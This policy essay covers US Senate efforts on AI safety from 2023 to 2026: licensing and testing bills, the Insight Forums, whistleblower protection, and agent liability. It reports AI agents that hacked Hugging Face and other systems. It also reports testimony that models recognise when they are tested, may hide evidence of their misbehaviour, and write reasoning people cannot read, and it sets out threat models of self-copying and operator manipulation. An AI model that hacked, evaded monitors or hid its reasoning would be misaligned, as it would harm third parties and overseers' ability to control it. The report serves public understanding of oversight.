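### From licenses to tests

Under this bill, a company could release a model that failed every test, as long as it participated in the program and handed over what the department asked for. The 2023 licensing plan would have let the oversight body refuse permission.

| Subject | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Requires a license from an independent body | Requires participation in tests, but not a good result |
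| Liability | Lets people sue and denies Section 230 protection | No provision |
| Transparency | Disclosures to users and the public | Disclosures to the Energy Department, and a plan for Congress |
| Exports | Limits on models and chips for adversaries | No provision |
| Children | Strict limits on AI products for them | No provision |

The bill also defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a system. A developer could therefore use a model internally for AI research without breaking the ban on deployment. The developer would still have to take part in the program, so the government might learn of the danger, but the bill would give officials no power to stop the work.

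In their statements introducing the bill, the senators argued for testing and did not mention licensing. The bill's stated purpose, that Congress should base its regulatory decisions on "empirical testing", suggests one reason for the change. This fits Amodei's warning that the science of testing was immature. If regulators can't yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a license might be little evidence of safety, and a few years of test results could help Congress design a better one.

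Politics probably mattered at least as much. By September 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and President Trump was turning away from his predecessor's safety-centered approach to AI, as FedScoop noted when the senators introduced the bill. A Republican who would never vote to require companies to get permission might accept a program that collected information. Hawley seems to have pitched the bill this way, saying in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, "It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly."

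The bill is modest compared with licensing, though few companies would see giving the government their model weights as minor. It also directs the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements within a year, so the sponsors postponed the fight over licensing more than they gave it up.

### What the two senators fear

Blumenthal treats AI mainly as a consumer safety problem that could become a catastrophe. At one hearing in 2023 he proposed scorecards for AI models, similar to nutrition labels, and at the next he proposed defenses against rogue AI. When he introduced the 2025 bill, he complained that companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products, and he wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).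 He did not mention extinction or loss of control there, although the bill covers both. He may have thought that jobs and infrastructure would persuade more people.

Hawley's main concern is that AI will make a few companies too powerful. At the July 2023 hearing he listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and said that he had no interest at all in corporate profits. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves". This resembles Sherman's fear of ambitious machines, since in both cases ordinary people lose the ability to say no to something more powerful than they are. But Hawley's nightmare could come true even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, so better control over AI would not prevent it.

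Hawley's concern for workers is about human dignity as well as wages and jobs. In May 2023 he worried about an AI that would know "each of us better than ourselves" and use that knowledge to provoke reactions for profit. He quoted the psychologist Carl Jung's view that technology had outpaced people's moral ability to use it. People with well-paid jobs could still suffer such manipulation, so retraining programs or unemployment benefits would not satisfy him.

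Hawley also argued at a September 2026 hearing that AI agents that hacked into hospitals and banks were "a product", and that people who make a product recklessly should pay for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. A company could not use the defense that the AI had acted on its own. But a company that took reasonable care and still lost control of its model would presumably owe nothing under the recklessness standard.

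### Cost, delay and large firms

*S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a review on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the 2025 bill provides no new money. The Energy Department would have to hire people who could attack the world's most advanced AI systems and pay them from its existing budget. The Secretary could ask for more funding in the plan for Congress, but the plan might come almost a year into the program. Blumenthal said in 2023 that what mattered about a new agency was "its real enforcement power and the resources invested in it", but his bill would provide enforcement power without new funding.

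Chemical Facility Security News also called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The sponsors evidently want regulation to follow, since the bill requires a plan for it. But Congress would have to pass another law to put that plan into effect, and opponents could try to defeat that law.

Many Republicans object that rules would slow American companies down and help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at Hawley's September 2026 hearing, "What we don’t want to do is fall behind China." How much delay the bill would cause depends on the Energy Department. The bill does not require a company to wait for test results before releasing a model, but a slow or excessive request for information could hold up a release, because a company could not deploy a model until it complied.

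Blumenthal has long maintained that safeguards "are not in opposition to innovation" because people won't adopt technology they don't trust. This is a fair point about consumer products, but it doesn't answer the worry about China, whose developers would face no American tests. Hawley answers that the tests would serve national security. He told Raw Story that the government needed to track those risks "because that's a big one". Amodei gave a fuller answer in 2023, when he argued that keeping advanced chips from adversaries would give the United States enough of a lead to hold its own companies to strict standards. The 2023 framework combined export limits with licensing in much this way. The 2025 bill has no export limits, so its supporters need other laws for those.

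Regulation can also favor large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over far more revenue. The computing threshold protects most small companies, because few can afford such a large training run. But the bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so a startup that adapted a very large open-weight model, which anyone can download, might have to join the program. A fine of $1 million a day could bankrupt that startup within weeks, while a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could pay it for years.

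Hawley would presumably dislike this result, given his views on corporate power. The sponsors could fix much of it by tying fines to revenue and exempting small companies that make limited changes to someone else's model.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill did not advance in its first year. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs that committee, has made overriding state AI laws a priority.

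Within about a week of the September 2026 warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. They argued that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" left no doubt that AI agents could damage the country's computer systems, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

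House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that senators of both parties also expected no action. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business that included a budget and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with his own AI bill, thought passing one would be impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after them.

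The bill did not get a vote that month. On September 30, during the Senate's last week of work before the election, Blumenthal was still urging his colleagues to support it.

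## The Senate AI Insight Forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 with the Indiana Republican Todd Young, the New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds. The first, on September 13, was a closed meeting where more than 65 senators met Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Brad Smith of Microsoft and other executives, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Smith had testified at Blumenthal and Hawley's public hearing the day before. The first session was general, and the other eight covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. More than 150 experts had taken part by the time the series ended on December 6.

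### Why Schumer wanted forums

Schumer gave his reasons in a June 2023 speech, which Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. At a hearing, senators question witnesses for five minutes each, often on different issues. He thought that by the time Congress had worked out a policy this way, AI would have "evolved into something new". He wanted people who disagreed to argue around a table and do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

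His argument gets some support from the May 2023 hearing, where Blumenthal did not press Sam Altman on whether he feared human extinction. Experts around a table could have pressed him. But the public knows how Altman answered only because the hearing had a transcript.

Reporters and the public could not attend the forums, and senators could not ask questions at the first one. Schumer's office published his opening and closing remarks and the experts' written statements. Most of what outsiders know about the discussions comes from participants who spoke to the press afterward. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) collects many of their accounts.

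### The doomsday forum

The eighth forum, on the morning of December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The 17 participants included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July. Others included a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had one hour to discuss risks and one to discuss solutions.

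Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any of the forum, Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. Only five senators besides the hosts went to the national security forum that afternoon, so low attendance at this one doesn't prove that senators found its subject silly.

Schumer began by asking each participant to give, in 30 seconds or less, a "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would prove disastrous for humanity, and a "p(hope)". One participant told Axios that it was "kind of surreal" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Some declined to answer. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, gave a double-digit figure. He said afterward that the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent)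 and Russian roulette (about 17 percent) were all unacceptable.

Russell rejected the question, saying that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. A forecast of AI catastrophe has to include a guess about what governments will do to prevent it, but Schumer wanted the forecast to decide what the government should do.

Russell also noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This is one participant's impression, and nobody published the full list of answers. Money may have biased the people who answered zero, as Russell believed, but people who already think AI is safe are also more likely to invest in it or work for an AI company.

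### Four written statements

In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people would lose control of smarter-than-human AI if developers built it with anything like their current understanding. He expected AI to pass human ability soon after matching it, as it had in chess. He also expected researchers to eventually automate tasks such as manipulating people and planning how to gain power. An AI better than people at those tasks, he argued, could get its way whenever its goals conflicted with theirs. It would not need to hate people to do so, just as humans have wiped out many other species without hostility because human goals conflicted with those species' needs.

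Bourgon did not think developers could reliably give an AI the right goals, because they "grow" AI systems more than they build them. Developers write a learning algorithm, which produces a network of up to trillions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. He concluded that human extinction was the most likely outcome if someone built smarter-than-human AI before researchers had solved alignment. He added that the AI systems of 2023 posed no such threat.

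His argument shows that such an AI would be unpredictable better than it shows that the AI would be lethal. The argument for lethality depends on most of the goals an AI might acquire conflicting with human survival, and his main support for this is the comparison with other species. But his proposals could make sense even at odds as low as Beyer's one in 1,000. He wanted a federal office that could license frontier developers, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

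Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued that developers should have to show regulators that an AI system is safe before anyone can use it, as companies must for nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines. Since "safe" was too vague to enforce, he proposed starting with a few "red lines" and, as he had suggested in July, removing from the market any system that crossed them. Developers would have to prove in advance that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Every copy of an open-source model, which anyone can download, would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

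No developer in 2023 could have proved that its chatbot would never defame anyone, so a strict version of this rule would have banned every chatbot. Russell didn't say what should happen to existing products while companies learned how to make AI predictable. His plan for open-source models has another problem, because he noted that users can easily remove the safeguards from these models, and they might be able to remove the shutdown code too.

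Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought that talk of "God-like AI" misled people by presenting a story as fact. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compared it to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she thought halting physics research because of that fear would have been a mistake.

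The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, while nobody had similar evidence about AI smarter than people. After the forum, Russell said that people were entitled to be skeptical of the risk if they knew how to control such a system, but that no one in the room had claimed to know.

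Omaar did not want senators to ignore the risk, since they could not tell which experts were right. She proposed an institute like the one that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it and alert the world if anyone built it. AI companies could choose whether to take part. A shared definition would have been useful, but if Bourgon was right, an alert issued only once AGI existed might come too late.

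Janet Haven, who directed the research institute Data & Society, wanted Congress to begin with harms people already suffered, such as racial bias in medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and said they should not distract Congress from these harms. But she accepted that doomsday was a possible risk, and argued that laws against today's harms would help with later ones. If companies had to test their systems and report the results, the government could more easily spot new dangers. A legal right to refuse unsafe AI would also help people who feared extinction.

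This works only if the tests cover the right things. A check for racial bias in a hiring program will not reveal whether a model deceives its developers. Events have also weakened Haven's claim about evidence. She gave a very powerful machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure as one example of a thought experiment. Anthropic's Mythos and the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face have made that scenario less hypothetical, though neither attacked a power grid.

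Bourgon, Russell and Haven disagreed deeply about extinction risk, but all three wanted the government to require tests before companies released AI systems, which could have given senators a starting point for a compromise.

### What Schumer took from it

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, and spoke of a push toward an AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god". He said the aim was to consider what guardrails, "if any", the country needed, not to cause panic.

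In his closing remarks two hours later, Schumer no longer included the qualifier "if any". Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, said that "we must create and enforce guardrails" to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom, and that these should also cover long-term risks. He called alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk" and said that the federal government should help make it happen quickly. The most powerful member of the Senate had clearly acknowledged existential risk. But his office may have drafted the statement in advance, so the discussion may not have changed his mind.

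Schumer presented his conclusions as points on which "we can all agree", but not all of them had unanimous support. For example, he said that competition among open-source developers could be a powerful aid to safety if leading companies took a more open approach, but Russell had written that open-source language models dramatically increased every risk he described. Schumer also left out the strongest proposals, including licenses, a chip registry and proof of safety before release.

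Schumer declined to give his own p(doom) but told the press that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, Axios reported. This may be partly because the hosts had invited investors and company executives as well as critics of AI. Young told reporters there were "many gradations" between doomsday and safety, and that he wanted a way to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in".

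### The May 2024 roadmap

The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap for AI policy on May 15, 2024. They renamed the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and gave the subject a little over a page. They encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, but proposed no penalty for releasing them anyway.

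"Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence," the roadmap four senators released after the forums, suggested that Senate committees consider rules based on what AI systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks, and work out when the government should require tests before release. It also asked committees to examine the differences between closed and open-source models. It did not propose licenses or a new regulator for AI, or set the committees a deadline.

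The roadmap discusses AGI in its chapter on national security. The senators noted that experts disagreed about what AGI was, and asked committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a suitable policy. Schumer had asked 17 experts much the same question, giving each 30 seconds to answer. The senators also asked committees to help intelligence agencies continue to monitor foreign work on AGI.

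The senators were much more specific about money. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, a level that everyone at the second forum had endorsed. The chapter on risk may be so vague because the senators were looking for consensus, an approach that gives a few confident optimists something close to a veto. By the senators' own account, the experts at the eighth forum "varied substantially" in how worried they were but mostly agreed on the need for more research.

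Even research on alignment received less attention than Schumer's closing statement had suggested. The senators gave transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security as examples of research on trustworthy AI. But they supported funding for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that worked on AI testing, and for research into the risks of particular AI capabilities.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects reactions to the Senate's AI roadmap. Some in industry, including IBM's chief executive, praised the roadmap.

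### The Romney framework and bill

A month before the roadmap came out, four other senators sent the working group a more concrete plan. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called the plan the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI. The senators meant the risk that foreign adversaries, terrorists or other "bad actors" would use AI to make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

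AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the text. The plan covered future models that exceeded the computing threshold Hawley and Blumenthal later used and were either general-purpose or intended for one of the four dangerous fields. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power would vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a model, protect it from theft, and obtain a license before releasing it. Low-risk models might be licensed for open-source release, and riskier ones only for use by vetted customers. The senators offered four options for the oversight body, including the Commerce Department and a new agency.

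The working group did not mention this plan in its roadmap. The licensing reviews would have considered only the four named risks, so a model that resisted shutdown but gave no help with weapons could have passed. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for addressing extreme risks but urged them to also cover loss of control. It recommended testing models for dangerous autonomy during training, because a model might copy itself out of a developer's computers or manipulate its operators before its release.

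The senators did not take this advice. In December 2024 they introduced a bill with a fifth sponsor, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill added radiological threats to the list but barred the office from requiring tests for any risk not on it. The office could still study new dangers and report them to Congress.

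Developers would have run a test designed by the office and sent in the results. The test would have measured how much a model added to what a person could do without it. This standard is sensible because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have banned its release if the safeguards were too weak. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors' summary from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, promised a "presumption of approval", so the office would have needed a reason to say no, whereas the framework had required a developer to earn a license.

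Unlike the testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced nine months later, this one would have let the government block a model because of poor test results. But it would have addressed loss of control only indirectly. For instance, a test for hacking ability could reveal that a model was able to break into other computers, whether or not a person told it to.

Romney was about to retire, and the Congress had only two weeks left. A page from the science policy news service FYI, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action on the bill after its introduction. The bill expired in January 2025.

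### The dispute over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended the first forum, said that closed sessions for "tech giants" set a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public meetings. They repeated the criticism on November 30, 2026, the day before Senate Democrats chose Schumer to be majority leader again. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argued that bipartisan bills on deceptive election content, data privacy and high-risk AI had failed partly because secrecy kept the press and the public from understanding the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

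Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The working group defended the forums, saying they supplemented public hearings and let experts who rarely met have an "unvarnished discussion". Some senators found them useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected the first one to be "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot.

Secrecy probably wasn't the main reason the bills failed. Blumenthal and Hawley held open hearings on AI the same year, and their licensing plan did not become law either. With a Republican House and a 60-vote hurdle in the Senate, Schumer could not have passed much without Republican support even if he had televised every forum.

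The critics have a stronger case on accountability. Voters can read what Blumenthal asked about rogue AI in July 2023, but they can't find out what, if anything, Baldwin or Padilla asked in December. The experts who put the chance of catastrophe at zero also never had to defend that number in public.

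## Former AI company employees who testified to Congress

Four former AI company insiders testified in public and under oath on September 17, 2024. They appeared before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee at its sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on a team that studied how people could control AI smarter than themselves, before resigning that February. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference at Facebook.

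On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" for a different subcommittee. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, testified there. The hearing took place two months after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face.

### What the insiders said in 2024

Toner thought insiders and the public differed most about AGI. She said outsiders often treated it as science fiction or marketing, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seriously trying to build it. Many people at these companies expected to succeed within 10 or 20 years, she said, and some thought it could take only one to three years. Many also believed that, at worst, the technology could cause human extinction. Toner did not endorse any of these estimates and said she didn't know how long the country had to prepare. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records the exchanges.

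In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told senators that someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He had trained for years in high school for an international computer science competition. OpenAI's earlier AI had failed to qualify for it, but a model announced days before the hearing did well enough for a gold medal. When Blumenthal asked for predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders said he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 percent or more, though it would probably take longer.

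His most concrete claim was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. If a foreign government stole a dangerous model before anyone understood it, the developer's own safeguards would no longer matter.

All four witnesses described incentives that worked against safety. Saunders said OpenAI often promised customers a release date and then fitted the safety work into the time left. Toner recalled that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Mitchell said it was hard to get promoted for preventing bad headlines, because nobody could prove they would have appeared otherwise. Harris told a story he had heard at big tech companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing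 the companies. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only has to do better on safety than its worst rival.

Hawley read out Altman's 2023 statement that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts, and asked Toner if it was accurate. She said the company could accurately be described that way, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer was fair to a company she had left on bad terms, which makes her criticisms more credible.

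### What they asked for and how senators responded

Toner wanted transparency rules for developers, research on measuring AI and making it safe, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government and clearer liability. She argued that these steps would be useful whether or not very powerful AI arrived soon. Saunders asked for outside tests before and after release, and an independent oversight body like the one in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. Harris wanted licensing and liability.

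Mitchell doubted that the goal of AGI made sense. She didn't know what it would mean for a machine to have human-level intelligence, and preferred models built for specific tasks because people could test them more rigorously. Harris had come to AI through work on bias and elections. He said he had attended conferences with researchers who feared extinction and had found almost no disagreement with them about policy.

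The senators were friendly, but many of their questions had little to do with catastrophe. Among the Democrats, Klobuchar asked about fake election ads and payment for journalists, and Padilla asked about an agreement that let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Durbin asked whether the government could regulate an industry whose technology it didn't understand. Blumenthal spoke at length about AGI, but also about sexual images of children.

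Republicans' concerns were just as varied. John Kennedy asked what good a license would do and why existing contract law and tort law, which lets people sue over harm, were not enough. He told the witnesses that "the American people don't understand what you're talking about", and that he often didn't either. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted a federal privacy law, then asked whether AI that acts carries different risks from AI that thinks. Toner replied that agents were still "pretty basic", but that all the leading companies were working on them.

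During the main rounds of questions, nobody asked Saunders why he thought AGI might be three years away. He had given senators a reason they could check, the jump in competition results, and they could have asked how well such results predict the ability to do most jobs.

### Protection for people who speak up

Saunders testified that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. After the press exposed these terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In July, five senators who caucus with the Democrats, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman and asked him to confirm this. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote in August to ask for the company's current agreements.

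Ending such agreements would not solve the whole problem. Toner pointed out that much of what worried insiders was legal, so it was unclear whether existing whistleblower laws protected people who reported it. An employee who thinks a company has rushed its tests for biological weapons risk may have no legal violation to report. Saunders wanted protection for people who report serious risks to society, and a clear place in government for them to take their concerns.

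Grassley introduced a bill along these lines, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on May 15, 2025. Its original cosponsors were Hawley, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Schatz and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, the bill would protect current and former employees who report a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Toner's objection would no longer apply, because a worker could report a danger that no law yet forbids.

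Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, back pay and compensation for damages, according to Capitol Releases. These remedies suit employees who are fired, but reinstatement would mean little to Saunders or Kokotajlo, who both resigned because they had lost confidence in OpenAI. The bill would help people like them mainly by making it safe to talk to the government after they leave.

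Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy, because it concerns employment. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors, only one of whom sits on Cassidy's committee, and no action after the referral. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu planned to lead a House version.

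The Senate bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. It has had support from both parties since Grassley introduced it, and it requires much less of companies than licensing would, so partisan disagreement about catastrophic risk probably doesn't explain its lack of progress. The committee responsible for it mostly handles health, schools and workplaces, and may have had other priorities.

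### Kokotajlo's testimony in 2026

Three weeks before his hearing, Hawley opened an investigation into how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in. In his letter to Altman, he wrote that three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the hearing, he said he was unsure that AI would cause extinction but was deeply concerned about the attacks, according to *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse).

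Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. That is short notice for a chief executive. The spokesperson also said the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Those meetings were private, so the public could not compare what OpenAI said in them with what a former employee said under oath.

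Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in 2024, partly to speak more freely. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that AI systems already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which were starting to train AI to do the rest of the research. He guessed that they had about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

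He compared people at these companies today to managers of AI employees. After full automation, he said, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI-written explanations to follow what was happening. Board members can fire a chief executive, but only if they find out that something is wrong.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why they might not find out. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test reveals less about how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he said this was becoming less informative. And AI systems are getting so good at hacking that they might cover up evidence of their misbehavior.

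Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. He called training another model to translate it a "very brittle solution" because people would then have to trust the translator.

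Kokotajlo asked Congress for much more transparency, including disclosure of companies' incident logs and of how much computing power they use to make AI safe. He also wanted the government to shift computing power away from automating research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. If they cut that to 10 percent, the share left for products and safety work would rise from 50 to 90 percent.

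This would probably slow automation substantially but would be hard to enforce. A company could relabel research as safety work or product development, and inspectors would need detailed access to tell the difference. Kokotajlo suggested watching whether progress toward automated research slowed, which would also require companies to share their internal measurements.

### Who pays for the damage

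At the hearing, Hawley said, "If you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained why existing law might not guarantee this. He told senators that if they took a report on the Hugging Face attack and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession.

A prosecution would also be difficult because the law recognizes criminal intent in an employee but not in software. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. No one at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not bring a charge under the law as it stands, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

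Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that companies could no longer plead ignorance, since their agents had hacked outsiders several times. This is a strong argument that another attack would be careless, but a weaker one under the hacking law, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is doing so now.

Ohm thought that negligence and product-liability suits, and laws against unfair business practices, could cover some cases, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. He proposed letting victims of attacks by AI agents sue under the hacking law. He also wanted strict liability for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, which would make a company pay even if it had been careful. Hugging Face would probably have had to sue under the first proposal, since the attack injured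 no one. Strict liability would give companies the most reason to prevent severe accidents, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so even this rule wouldn't make it cover the full damage from a catastrophe.

By October 1, Hawley had introduced his promised liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. That would remove much of the problem of intent, but victims would still bear the losses when reasonable safeguards failed, which they would not under Ohm's strict liability.

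Several businesses may also share responsibility for one agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's computers and harms another firm with it. The model's developer may never have heard of the agent, and the company that built the agent may not know how the model was trained. A rule that puts all the blame on the developer could discourage open models, while one that puts it all on the user would give developers little reason to make those models safer.

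### How the questions changed

In 2024, senators mostly asked what AI companies were doing and what kinds of rules might help, and only Blackburn asked about agents in any depth. The 2026 hearing was entirely about agents. Senators discussed a specific attack and asked who was liable, how anyone could monitor such agents, and whether companies had to report incidents.

The two panels had different members and responsibilities, which explains part of the contrast. But the senators who took part in both also changed their focus. Hawley went from checking Altman's promises to writing penalties for hacking by AI agents, and Blumenthal moved from licensing to testing.

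Party differences were clearer in 2026 than in 2024. In 2024 Hawley invited Toner to explain why competition with China was no excuse for doing nothing, and no Republican on the panel disputed her answer. In 2026 most of his Republican colleagues stressed keeping up with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the panel's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments were not enough. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, so interest in basic transparency was still bipartisan.

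Hawley also rejected the AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. He did not want them "colluding any further". Kokotajlo's case for government intervention is stronger if leading developers cannot legally agree to slow down together.

### How much insider testimony should count

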